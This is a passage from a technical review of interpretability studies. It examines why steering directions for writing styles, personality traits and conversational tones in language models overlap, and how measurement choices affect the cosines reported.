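For a typical aspect, the shared component is longer than the remainder. The remainders average 0.63 of the full length. Because the two parts are at right angles, the squares of their lengths add up to 1, so a remainder of 0.63 goes with a shared component of 0.78. Tran and colleagues describe about two thirds of each direction as lying outside the shared component, which makes the remainders sound larger than they are.

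The remainder lengths also limit what the original cosines can have been. The shared components of tone and vocabulary contribute 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87 to their cosine, and the remainders can add or subtract at most 0.36 × 0.37 = 0.13. Tone and vocabulary must therefore have had a cosine of at least 0.73 or so. For tone and figurative language, the same calculation gives something between 0.22 and 0.82. (These are rough figures, since they treat the average author as if he or she were a real one.)

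The numbers for perspective and structure may be unreliable because their standard deviations are too large. If the researchers removed the shared component by plain projection, the remainder can't be longer than the original direction, so these ratios can't exceed 1. Ratios that average 0.82 over 15 authors can then have a standard deviation of at most 0.40, but the reported value for perspective is 0.49, and structure has the same problem. Either the table contains an error or the researchers removed the shared component in some other way.

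After the removal, 9 of the 15 pairs (60%) had negative cosines. Tran and colleagues interpret this as conflict between aspects, but the removal alone would make all 15 cosines negative if the aspects shared one component equally and were otherwise unrelated.

The real directions don't share the component equally. A more realistic example has six directions of length 1, with components of 0.93, 0.93, 0.84, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 along a common axis, that are otherwise unrelated. Removing their first principal component leaves remainders of about 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and three of 0.80, much like those in the table. It also makes the cosine negative for 14 of the 15 pairs, all except the pair with the two largest shared components, which here would be tone and vocabulary.

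Six pairs stayed positive, while this baseline predicts only one. Exactly six would be positive and nine negative if the remainders formed two groups of three, aligned within each group and opposed between them. Consistent with this, Tran and colleagues report that perspective and structure point the opposite way from syntax and vocabulary. Judging by the remainder lengths, figurative language probably belongs with perspective and structure, and tone with syntax and vocabulary, though this is a guess.

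### Do the remainders carry style?

In the steering experiment described earlier, adding the remainders to the shared component raised the score for matching the target author, which suggests that the remainders carry style. Tran and colleagues also tested each part on its own and at two strengths. Without steering, the score was −0.196.

| Vector added to the activations | Score at strength 0.4 | Score at strength 0.5 |
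| --- | --- | --- |
| Remainders only | −0.218 | −0.166 |
| Shared component only | 0.088 | 0.267 |
| Shared component plus remainders | 0.241 | 0.339 |
| Full directions, merged without splitting | 0.287 | 0.378 |

Adding the remainders to the shared component improves the score at both strengths. Increasing them to 1.5 times their normal size raised the score further, to 0.359, although the rise wasn't perfectly steady. The remainders don't fully cancel when averaged, although they would if the overlap were equal. Adding their plain average to the shared component raised the score from 0.267 to 0.315.

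The remainders seem to fail on their own, and Tran and colleagues conclude that they need the shared component as an anchor. The remainders' scores are negative, but so is the score without steering, so they have very little effect on their own and don't push the text away from the author. One possible reason is that the push is too small. The full merged vector also had no benefit at a strength of 0.1, where the score was −0.220, and it only began to work well at around 0.3. Steering with the remainders alone at several times the usual strength would show whether they need the shared component or only more strength.

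The shared component might reflect only the style of the model that wrote the rewrites. If so, a direction computed from a single neutral rewrite should work about as well, since it would reflect that style too, but it scored only 0.055. This suggests that the shared component also contains something about the individual author, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers chose the steering strength differently for the two tests.

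### Personality traits and conversational tones

Personality traits aren't styles, but Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, give a complete table of cosines between the directions for the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. For each trait, they subtracted the average activation on 5,000 texts low in the trait from the average on 5,000 texts high in it. They used the activation at the last token of each text and combined the layers, giving more weight to those that best separated high from low. Their main model was Llama-3-8B.

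| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

The negative cosines all involve neuroticism, and their sign depends on which end of that trait we name. If we reverse it and call it emotional stability, all ten cosines are positive, with an average of 0.39. Each trait has its own contrast texts, so a shared neutral baseline can't explain the overlap. The five directions may all contain some general pleasantness, since most people would rather be agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, stable and open than the opposite. The largest overlap is between extraversion and openness, and people's scores on these two traits also tend to rise together.

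Bhandari and colleagues also found that three principal components account for 93 to 96% of the variance among the five directions in each of four models, which they take as evidence of a compact personality subspace. But with only five directions, three components would account for 60% of the variance even if the directions were perpendicular and equally long, or 75% after subtracting the mean. The directions do overlap, but the cosines are a better measure of how much than these percentages. Personality directions don't always overlap this much. The trait vectors in PERSONA, another steering method, are nearly perpendicular.

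Ghasemi and colleagues studied conversational tones, which are closer to style. They computed directions for expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise answers in Llama-3.2-3B, the model that Tran and colleagues used. At layer 14, the cosine similarities between pairs of directions ranged from −0.45 for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic.

The prompts explain much of this. As in the personality study, each tone is contrasted with its own opposite. The opposite of casual is "stiff, formal, bureaucratic", and the opposite of empathetic is cold, detached and clinical. A model would probably write similar prose for both opposites, and subtracting similar prose makes the two directions more alike. The prompt for expertise asks for research citations and advanced terminology, which make answers longer, while the opposite of concise is a long answer with plenty of background.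 Expert answers are therefore likely to resemble the texts that the concise direction points away from. A different opposite for concise, such as an answer of ordinary length, might have produced a weaker conflict.

Ghasemi and colleagues measured these cosines at many layers and found that the same pair of tones could be aligned at one layer and opposed at another. Some pairs went from nearly perpendicular to strongly opposed. A reported overlap, such as 0.46 between casual and empathetic, is therefore incomplete without the layer, even when the model and prompts are fixed.

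Averaging cosines over layers can hide overlap between directions. Ghasemi and colleagues averaged the cosines for 13 personality traits over all of the model's layers, found that most averages were small, and concluded that the directions are largely distinct. But a pair with a cosine of 0.4 in half of the layers and −0.4 in the other half would also average zero, even though its directions are not close to perpendicular in any layer. The few large averages, such as 0.76 for deception and dishonesty, are easier to interpret because they require large cosines of the same sign in many layers.

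### Axes that nobody named in advance

All these studies begin with a list of styles or traits, which may not match the distinctions that a model makes. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) used no such list in *Sampling Reveals Style*. They gave a model one prompt, such as a request to describe a thunderstorm, and sampled 30 answers at a high temperature, which makes the output more varied. They averaged the activations over each answer at the second-to-last layer and took the first two principal components of the 30 averages. Then they steered the model in both directions along each component and used a second model to label the difference in one word. The labels included "formality" and "sarcasm".

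To check the names, eight people read the same 20 prompts and listed the style controls they would like for each one. In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic names matched something on these lists. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% did, because its main components mostly captured formatting and structure.

Both percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how easily a name could match. A name counted as a match if its embedding, the list of numbers that a separate model assigns to the word, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a requested control. In one run on Qwen, 62.5% of the names matched under this rule, but only 25% matched when the words had to be identical. The eight people together also made about 31 requests per prompt, so a common name like "formality" had many chances to match. The most useful comparison is with components computed from embeddings of the answers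 instead of the model's activations, where 38.4% of the names matched. Names for components from Qwen's activations matched much more often than this, while those from DeepSeek's matched no more often.

Mallavarapu and Gu call the DeepSeek result "structural entanglement" and suggest that the model's training tied style to format. Their data support a weaker claim, because they looked only at the first two principal components. Components are ordered by variance, so if some of the 30 answers are bulleted lists and others are paragraphs, that difference will probably come first. As they acknowledge, style could still have its own direction in a later component.

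The two components for each prompt are always at right angles. Mallavarapu and Gu note that this is true by definition, yet they also write that the model's activations are organised "along orthogonal stylistic axes", as if it were a result. It tells us nothing about whether the styles overlap. Take the made-up playful and poetic directions from earlier, $v_1$ and $v_2$, which have a cosine of 0.64. Suppose that a model's answers vary equally and independently in how playful and how poetic they are. The covariance matrix of the activations is then proportional to

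$$v_1v_1^\top+v_2v_2^\top ,$$

and its principal components point along $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, with variances in the ratio 1.64 to 0.36. These components are exactly perpendicular, although the two styles are only 50 degrees apart. Neither component is playful or poetic, either. The first runs from plain answers to answers that are both, and the second runs from poetic to playful.

### Why the results differ so much

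Pairs of opposite styles are a good test of how much the method matters, because there is little doubt about how they should relate. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports a cosine above 0.5 between the steering vectors for writing in capital letters and in lowercase. No text can be in both, but each vector presumably also encodes that the user gave an unusual instruction about letters.

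The unpublished working draft *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of 134 personality adjectives and comparing the resulting changes to the model's weights. Weight changes aren't activations, but the two gave similar maps of the adjectives. In the first stage of training, the model learned to prefer answers in character over answers by an opposite character. In the second, it imitated transcripts of itself speaking in character. The first stage left the weight changes for opposite adjectives slightly opposed, while the second left them slightly aligned, apparently because all the transcripts share a first-person, confessional manner.

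| Opposites | What each was contrasted with | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty and dishonesty (Ghasemi and colleagues) | Its own opposite | −0.52 |
| Opposite personality adjectives, first stage | Its own opposite | −0.08 |
| The same adjectives, second stage | Nothing | 0.12 |
| Capitals and lowercase | Probably text without the instruction | Above 0.5 |

The directions overlap more when the contrast leaves in more of what the two opposites share. This probably also explains why the two studies of Llama-3.2-3B differ. Tran and colleagues measured every aspect from the same author's text, which makes the directions more similar, while Ghasemi and colleagues used a separate pair of prompts for each tone. Ghasemi and colleagues also took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, whereas Tran and colleagues averaged over finished text.

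Some technical choices, such as how a direction is computed, matter much less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares directions from a difference of means with directions from a classifier's weights, for compassion and honesty in two models. The two directions had an average cosine between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases and 0.80 in the fourth.

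*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares steering vectors predicted by a trained network with ordinary steering vectors for the same individual authors. The two kinds were about equally long, but their cosines averaged between −0.03 and −0.05. Vectors meant to produce the same style can therefore be nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine between vectors from different methods is not evidence that the styles differ. Even within a single method, a low cosine shows only that those particular vectors point in very different directions, because a model may have more than one direction that produces a given style.

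The average cosine also depends on which styles are compared, and will be higher for a list full of near-synonyms than for one chosen for variety. The largest list gives a rough idea of what is typical. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three large models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and subtracted the mean of all the characters. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the resulting vectors.

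These numbers put a floor under the overlap. If the vectors are equally long and component $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the variance, then the average squared cosine over all pairs is

$$\overline{\cos^2}=\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

If four components together hold 70% of the variance, they contribute at least 4 × 0.175² = 0.12, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.35, ignoring sign. With 19 components, the typical cosine is about 0.16. Random directions in models of this size would have cosines of about 0.01. The directions for hundreds of characters therefore overlap far more than random directions would, even after the researchers have removed what all the characters share. These overlaps can be positive or negative, and their size means that most characters are neither independent of one another nor close to identical.

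### What this suggests about playful, poetic and skeptical

The best evidence on the running example comes from a second list that Lu and colleagues used, which has 240 traits, including "poetic", instead of characters. They ranked the traits by how similar their vectors were to the model's activations when it answered in its usual assistant persona. In Gemma 2 27B, poetic was among the five least similar traits. In Qwen 3 32B, the bottom five were flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent and goofy, most of which could be called playful. Llama 3.3 70B had irreverent, sarcastic and flippant near the bottom. Among the characters, both the poet and the comedian were in Qwen's bottom five.

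So playful and poetic writing both seem to take a model a long way from its default. It is natural to infer that their directions overlap, but the inference needs large numbers to work. Suppose that both directions have length 1 and a component $a$ pointing away from the assistant. In the worst case their remainders point in exactly opposite ways, and the cosine is

$$a^2-(1-a^2)=2a^2-1 .$$

If the remainders are opposed, the cosine is positive only when $a$ is greater than 0.71. Lu and colleagues list the names at each end of the ranking but not the cosines, so we don't know whether $a$ is that large for poetic and goofy. If the remainders are unrelated, the cosine is $a^2$, so an $a$ of 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.25.

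Of the aspects of style that Tran and colleagues measured, tone and figurative language are the closest to playful and poetic. Their tone rewrites made funny text serious, and their figurative rewrites added or removed metaphors. The cosine between these two directions must have been between 0.22 and 0.82. However, that range applies to Reddit authors of every kind, and an angry author's tone direction has little to do with playfulness. The cosine between playful and poetic directions measured from plain answers is probably positive, but its size is unknown.

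Skepticism is harder to place, partly because it can be careful or cheeky. When Lu and colleagues looked for the main axis of variation among their characters, the evaluator, the reviewer and the examiner, whose work involves careful doubt, were each at the assistant's end in two of the three models. If a researcher's prompts ask for that kind of doubt, the skeptical direction may hardly point away from the assistant, and its overlap with playful and poetic could be small or negative. The skeptical answer about cats ("That's what everyone says") is cheekier, and closer to the irreverent and sarcastic traits at the far end. A direction computed from answers like that one would probably overlap much more with playful.

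## Which shared features could make playful, poetic and skeptical look alike

If the playful, poetic and skeptical directions do overlap, the cosines won't show what the styles have in common, but the three answers about cats suggest several possibilities. None of them sounds like a chat assistant, and all of them seem to have an author with attitudes. The playful and poetic answers share a metaphor. The playful and skeptical answers both offer an explanation that the writer doesn't quite mean. All three are also longer than the plain answer, at 33 to 38 words compared with 24. Any of these features could produce a shared component, but they would produce different patterns of overlap across the three pairs of styles, so experiments can tell them apart.

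### Departure from the assistant's register

Playful, poetic and skeptical writing may be alike only in that they all depart from the plain explanatory register. If a model represents "not talking like an assistant" as a direction, every such style moves the activations along it. All three pairs should then overlap when researchers measure each style as a difference from plain answers.

The closest thing to a measurement of such a direction is the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. They asked each of three models the same 240 questions under five system prompts per character, which gave 1,200 answers for each of the 275 characters. They also collected 1,200 answers from the default assistant, using neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt at all. At each layer, the axis is

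$$a=\bar h_{0}-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\bar h_r ,$$

where $\bar h_0$ is the average activation over the default answers, $R$ is the set of characters, and $\bar h_r$ is the average over the answers in which the model fully played character $r$. The axis points toward the assistant, so a style that departs from the assistant's register has a negative cosine with it.

This direction can also be found without using the default answers. The first principal component of the character vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer of every model. The default assistant was almost at one end of that component, but nearer the middle of the other components.

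Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the axis by telling the models to play characters close to the assistant, such as economists and debuggers. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "What is your name?" With moderate steering, the models began to claim human or software identities. With strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to theatrical, mystical, poetic prose. Qwen more often invented a human life story, though one of its strongly steered answers, while playing a debugger, included the line "I pray to the god of the code".

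So in two of the three models, poetic prose lies somewhere in the direction away from the assistant. The experiment couldn't show whether playful and skeptical prose lie there too, because the model that judged the outputs sorted them only into assistant, human, nonhuman and mystical. The mystical tone may also come from the list of characters, since the far end of the axis is an average over all of them, including an oracle, a ghost and a leviathan. A list of comedians and newspaper columnists might have produced jokes instead. Strong steering also damages prose, which can then be mistaken for mystical verse.

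Skeptical fits this candidate worst, since characters such as the evaluator and the reviewer tend to be close to the assistant. The trickster was at the far end in two of the three models. In Qwen, the traits furthest from the assistant included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic, which suit a poet or a joker better than a fact-checker.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the assistant's register with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large dictionary. They compared the small model Gemma-3-4B when it answered as itself, played four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and wrote stories. One feature was active in 4% of the answers the model gave as itself, in at least 97.5% of the answers in each of the janitor, robot and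 dog roles, and in every story. Strengthening this feature added literary devices, and suppressing it brought back the assistant's usual manner. They treat it as part of an "Immersive Simulation Mode".

No feature was found that produced only the assistant's way of talking, which seems to be what remains when the immersive features are inactive. If so, the playful, poetic and skeptical styles have no "assistant speech" feature to suppress. To overlap, they would have to activate the same immersive features, which seems doubtful for a skeptical answer.

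The evidence for playfulness is slightly stronger. When users wrote playfully, the feature was active in about 6% of the replies, compared with 4% overall, and the assistant sometimes answered with stage directions. But the 6% comes from 300 messages, so the difference could easily be chance. The replies to playful users also weren't necessarily playful themselves.

A good test would compute the axis from characters that have nothing to do with the three styles and then remove it from each style direction. If two styles have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other and cosines of $a_u$ and $a_v$ with the axis, the cosine between what is left is

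$$\frac{\rho-a_u a_v}{\sqrt{(1-a_u^2)(1-a_v^2)}} .$$

Suppose that playful and poetic have a cosine of 0.64. If each has a cosine of −0.8 with the axis, removing the axis from both directions reduces their cosine to zero. If each has a cosine of only −0.5 with it, a cosine of 0.52 remains, and something else must explain most of the overlap. Unlike removing the first principal component of the style directions, removing an axis computed from other texts doesn't automatically push the remaining cosines below zero. If the cosines barely change, the axis doesn't explain the overlap.

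### Figurative language

If a model has a general representation of figurative language (words used non-literally), the playful and poetic directions should both contain it. Skeptical answers don't particularly need metaphor, so this shared feature would mainly explain overlap between playful and poetic.

Figurativeness could be a shared feature only if the model represents it in general and not just particular metaphors. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, found evidence for a general representation in seven models. They used short sentences that differ in a single word, such as one about a warm welcome and one about warm coffee, and asked the models to label each as literal or metaphoric. They then used distributed alignment search to find a small part of the activation that controls the label. This method trains a subspace of 16 or 32 dimensions so that replacing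 only that part of a literal sentence's activation with values from metaphorical sentences changes the model's label, and vice versa. On sentences not used for training, the replacement flipped 64% to 84% of the labels, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues trained one joint subspace on metaphors from eight domains, such as temperature, taste and depth, and a separate subspace for each domain. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the joint subspace worked better in every domain. For adjectives of depth, it flipped 91% of the labels, compared with 34% for the subspace trained on depth alone. The joint subspace had more training data, but when the amounts were equal, it still did at least as well in six of the eight domains in Gemma 2 9B. Directions computed as a simple difference of means also carried over between parts of speech. In the Llama model, the direction from noun metaphors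 ("The book is a puzzle") pushed labels for adjectives from literal to metaphoric more strongly than the direction from adjective metaphors did.

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, found a single direction for concreteness in four model families. It separates literal from figurative uses of the same noun, and steering along it makes rewrites more literal or more figurative. But an essay on justice can be abstract without being figurative, so a direction for concreteness could also make poetic prose look like plain prose on abstract subjects.

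*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about metaphor in the small model Phi-2. Tuomi compared the model's activations for four adjectives, each in a literal and a metaphorical context, such as a bucket of cold ice and a cold reception at a party. The difference between the two activations promoted "tense" and "mood" for a cold reception, "gifted" and "grades" for a bright child, and "sarcastic" and "condescending" for a sharp review. These words related to the subject of each metaphor, and no common sign of figurative language appeared.

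The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Tuomi's prompts, the next word has to describe a temperature in one case and an atmosphere in the other, so the difference in subject probably outweighs everything else. Tuomi also points out that the method misses any component that doesn't align with a word in the model's vocabulary. Li and colleagues asked the models to label sentences, so their subspace may be specific to labelling rather than writing. However, steering suggests that the subspace also affects what the models write. When asked what "icy" means when it describes a pavement, the steered Llama model answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". Adding the difference of means turned between 26% and 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones. But explaining an adjective is very different from writing a poem, and the study used no poems.

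If Tuomi's account is right, the playful and poetic answers about cats overlap partly because both mention engines. That part of the overlap comes from shared content and would vanish if the two answers used different metaphors. Figurative language also seems to play a minor role in the overlap between aspects of an author's style, since Tran and colleagues found that the direction for figurative language lay mostly outside the shared component.

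Figurative language is easy to test as a cause of the overlap, because playful and poetic writing can both do without metaphor. A playful writer can use puns and teasing, and a haiku can simply describe a frog jumping into a pond. If playful and poetic directions computed from such texts overlap as much as the original ones, figurative language isn't the cause.

### Irony and distance from the literal claim

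A playful writer who answers "Because the engine's running, obviously" is pretending to believe the explanation, while a skeptical writer who asks "Because they're happy?" is repeating an explanation to doubt it. Neither sincerely asserts the explanation. If the model represents this difference between a text's literal meaning and what its writer means, playful and skeptical should overlap more with each other than either does with poetic.

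The evidence is indirect. Llama's sarcastic, irreverent and flippant traits are far from the assistant, and they suit both a joker and a scoffing skeptic. Lu and colleagues also grouped user messages by how far the model's next reply was from the assistant. Requests for a particular authorial voice, including one for something "rougher, more ironic", were among those that moved the model furthest away. But a writer who asks for irony is also asking for a voice and a departure from the usual register, so these results can't isolate the effect of irony.

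People can also avoid fully committing to a claim without being ironic. The poetic and skeptical answers both contain "may be". If the shared feature is weaker commitment of any kind, it links all three styles, and hedging in particular links poetic with skeptical. A useful experiment therefore has to vary irony while keeping the hedges the same.

To test whether irony links the styles, one could write each style in an ironic and a sincere version. A sincere skeptic might say that nobody has measured whether purring cats are happy, while an ironic one might pretend to congratulate everyone on having asked the cat. Sincere playfulness would be whimsical, and ironic playfulness would be mock-serious. If irony links the styles, the cosine between the ironic versions should be high and the cosine between the sincere versions much lower. If the two cosines are about equal, irony does not link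 the styles.

### An audible author

In the playful and skeptical answers about the larynx, the writer clearly talks to the reader and passes judgment, while the plain answer reveals nothing about who wrote it. Linguists call the attitudes a writer expresses stance, and a model might represent whether a text expresses a stance separately from which stance it expresses. If so, all three pairs of styles should overlap, although the poetic answer fits this explanation less well because it addresses nobody.

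The same applies to plain, opinionated prose, such as "Cats purr mainly to get fed, and their owners fall for it every time." This prediction distinguishes two explanations, voice and departure from the assistant's register. Pan and colleagues found a "be opinionated" component in fairly plain answers about climate change, which gives the prediction some support, although the shared neutral baseline could also have produced that component.

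In Danilov and colleagues' role-playing experiment, the English teacher and the janitor both spoke as named people. But the immersive feature was active in only 45% of the teacher's answers, and the teacher was the role closest to the assistant by their measure of shared features. So a text can have a definite speaker and still be close to the assistant's register.

Testing two more styles would show whether playful, poetic and skeptical writing look alike because they depart from the chat assistant's usual register or because they have a distinct authorial voice. A legal contract departs from that register but has no distinct voice, while a plain answer with strong opinions has a voice but stays closer to the register. If the playful direction overlaps with the contract's, the shared feature is departure from the register, and if it overlaps with the opinionated answer's, the shared feature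 is voice. A cosine near zero between the opinionated answer's direction and those of all three styles would refute the voice explanation.

### Length and elaboration

Answer length may be the most important explanation to rule out. Styled answers are often longer than plain ones because jokes, imagery and objections add words. If length changes the average activation, any two styles that both lengthen answers, or both shorten them, will look alike even if they share nothing else.

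Differences in text length can make style directions look alike. Tuomi found that the first token of a text in Phi-2 has an activation norm about twenty times that of the other tokens (941 compared with about 45 at layer 8). This token contributes about $941/n$ to the average over a text of $n$ tokens, which is 19 for 50 tokens and 9 for 100. Going from 50 to 100 tokens therefore shifts the average by more than 9, about a fifth of an ordinary activation's norm, even if the style stays the same. If the playful and poetic texts are both longer than the plain ones, both directions contain this shift.

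Averaging only over the model's answer avoids this problem, because the first token is in the prompt and is left out of the average. A token's position also affects its activation in other ways, so Tuomi recommends comparing texts of equal length and reading their activations at the same position. Longer answers usually contain more examples and qualifications, and this elaboration can make styles overlap even if position has no effect. Elaboration is also one of the side effects of steering.

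Length can't explain everything, since Danilov and colleagues limited all the answers and stories in their dataset to 50 tokens and still found large differences between the default assistant and the roles. But a cut at 50 tokens may remove the punchline of a joke, so it would be better to compare styles using complete answers of the same length. One could also compute a length direction by subtracting short plain answers from long plain ones, and remove it from the style directions. If the overlap remains after both corrections, length isn't the cause.

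### The same attention heads

Styles might also look alike because the same parts of the model produce them. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and computes an update, and the layer adds these updates together.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the heads that matter most for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist. They used the persona-vector recipe, but computed the difference of means separately for each head. A head's contribution score is

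$$s_i=\big\langle f(o_i)\,W_i,\; f(\mathrm{MHA})\big\rangle .$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, and $\mathrm{MHA}$ is the sum over all the heads in the layer. The function $f$ is the difference between the mean over the persona's prompts and the mean over neutral ones. A head scores highly if its contribution is large and points the same way as the layer's total. Because the contributions add up to that total, the scores add up to its squared length, and each score is one head's share of it. A head has a negative score if its contribution points against the total.

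In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three of the 28 heads in layer 20 scored highest for all six personas. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in layer 14 did. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads and tested them in several ways:

- They steered single heads while the model had neutral instructions. Each of the heads made the personas stronger, but which head worked best depended on the persona.
- They set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero while the prompt asked for a persona, starting with these three. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and general knowledge held up. Zeroing high-scoring heads in layers where steering had little effect did almost nothing.
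- They compared steering only these heads with steering the whole residual stream. In Qwen, as long as answers kept a coherence of at least 80 out of 100, steering the heads reached an average humour score of 60.7. Steering the residual stream at the end of the layer reached 17.8.

Hallucination was a partial exception. In Qwen it responded best at layer 19, and the researchers used three other heads there for the final comparison.

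Personas can share attention heads without having similar directions. The contribution score compares a head with the layer's total for the same persona, so it doesn't measure similarity between personas. If one head alone wrote perpendicular directions for humour and evil, it would get the full score for both, although their cosine would be 0. Each head in Qwen2.5-7B can write in 128 dimensions, so three heads can write in up to 384 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.05 in 384 dimensions, compared with 0.017 in the full space, so sharing the heads creates very little overlap by itself.

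The prompts suggest another reason why the same heads score highly. Every neutral prompt begins with "You are a helpful assistant", while every persona prompt names some other kind of assistant. A head that picks up any instruction to stop being the usual assistant would contribute to all six personas. That would be evidence for departure from the assistant's register and not for a general style mechanism. Contrasting humorous prompts with passionate ones would settle this, because both ask for a departure. (The passionate prompts also ask for "vivid metaphors", so even here figurative language isn't far away.)

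### Separate features for literary devices and tone

The sparse-feature study, by contrast, suggests that different styles have separate features. Danilov and colleagues started with between 11,755 and 31,357 active features at each of three layers and discarded those that were rare, equally common in all settings or dependent on the wording of the prompt. They then steered with each remaining feature in both directions on 12 prompts, and another model described what changed. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers, most of which they sorted into classes by their effects.

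| Class | Effect on the text | Features at layers 9, 17 and 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | More vivid, with more literary and poetic devices | 27, 35, 30 |
| Tone | A different register, such as formal, childlike or gritty | 5, 48, 36 |
| Concept | Objects and qualities from one field, such as teaching or machinery | 2, 24, 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Habits or identity of the assistant | 8, 5, 2 |

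Only a few percent of the features belonged to more than one class. Poetic writing presumably relies heavily on the Narrative features, and playful writing on Tone features such as the childlike ones. The two classes also emerge at different depths, since layer 9 already has many Narrative features but hardly any Tone features.

The classes also help to separate two of the candidates, literary language and departure from the assistant's register. Of the 92 Narrative features, which add literary devices, only 11 restored the assistant's register when suppressed. If literary language were only a departure from that register, suppressing any of the 92 should have restored it.

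Features in different classes can still have similar directions. One Assistant-inducing feature and one Narrative feature had a cosine similarity of 0.48, although their classes have nearly opposite effects. The sorting also exaggerates the separation between classes. The judging model had to describe the most coherent change each feature caused, so a feature with two effects would tend to get only one label. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are a matter of interpretation.

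Steering with random directions served as a check. Among the random directions with a consistent effect, at most 3% had a Narrative effect at any layer, compared with 15 to 25% of the real features, so the Narrative class is unlikely to be an accident of steering. The evidence for the Tone class is weaker at layer 9, where random directions changed the tone slightly more often than real features did (8% compared with 5%).

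A feature or neuron may also be active on literary text without helping the model produce it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, compared neuron activity in GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and on imitations by GPT-4. Switching off 50 neurons that distinguished the two raised the style score of the model's own prose from 0.793 to 0.997. If that is right, two styles could activate the same neurons when the model reads them, even if the model doesn't need those neurons to write in either style.

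Enkhbayar's study is too unreliable to be strong evidence. Its text gives the largest difference between Melville and the imitations as 1.4 standard deviations, while its tables give 3.12. Its style measures count features such as word length, commas and semicolons. Switching off neurons across four layers made the score worse by 21%. The study doesn't support irony as a shared feature either. Melville's story has a dry, ironic tone, but the neurons Enkhbayar examined responded to short words, clause boundaries and certain phrase structures.

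### The predictions side by side

All five candidate causes can be true at once, and three cosines aren't enough to separate them. Two of them, departure from the register and an audible author, predict the same result for all three pairs. The last column therefore gives a further prediction for each candidate. A failed prediction would count against that candidate.

| Candidate | Playful and poetic | Playful and skeptical | Poetic and skeptical | Further prediction |
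| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departure from the assistant's register | Overlap | Overlap | Overlap | The styles also overlap with a legal contract, and removing the Assistant Axis lowers the cosines |
| Figurative language | Overlap | Little | Little | The overlap disappears when neither text uses metaphor |
| Irony and distance from the claim | Little | Overlap | Little, unless hedging counts | The overlap disappears when both texts are sincere |
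| An audible author | Overlap | Overlap | Overlap | The styles also overlap with opinionated plain prose |
| Length and elaboration | Overlap if both are longer than plain answers | Same condition | Same condition | The overlap disappears when all answers have the same length |

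## Why the overlap arises: training text, limited dimensions, post-training or the measurement itself

Two style directions in a language model may overlap for four reasons, all of which can be partly true. Human writers may mix the styles, so that a model learns them together. The model may have too few dimensions to keep every feature separate. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, may have made one plain register the default, so that every other style is a departure from it. Or the overlap may come from the texts that researchers use to compute the directions. Even if an experiment showed that playful and poetic directions overlap because both contain a direction for figurative language, we would still not know how the overlap came about. Limited dimensions is the weakest explanation on its own, and the choice of texts almost certainly contributes something.

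### Writers mix the styles

If playful writers also tend to be poetic, a model that predicts their text may represent the two styles together. Each of this argument's three premises is open to an objection.

1. Playful, poetic and skeptical writing occur together more often than chance. Nobody seems to have counted, though, and some pairs may be rarer than chance. Satire is often both playful and skeptical, but few love poems question the evidence.
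2. A model predicts text better if it represents styles that occur together as partly the same thing. But it also gains from telling them apart, because a limerick and an elegy continue very differently.
3. The gain is large enough to shape the directions in a model with thousands of dimensions. A model that wide may have room to give each style a direction of its own, and small artificial networks do this when they have room.

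If all three premises hold, the overlap should appear during pretraining, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, before it is trained to be an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for directions at this stage. They computed directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow a system prompt, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait, or its opposite, and let the model continue the text.

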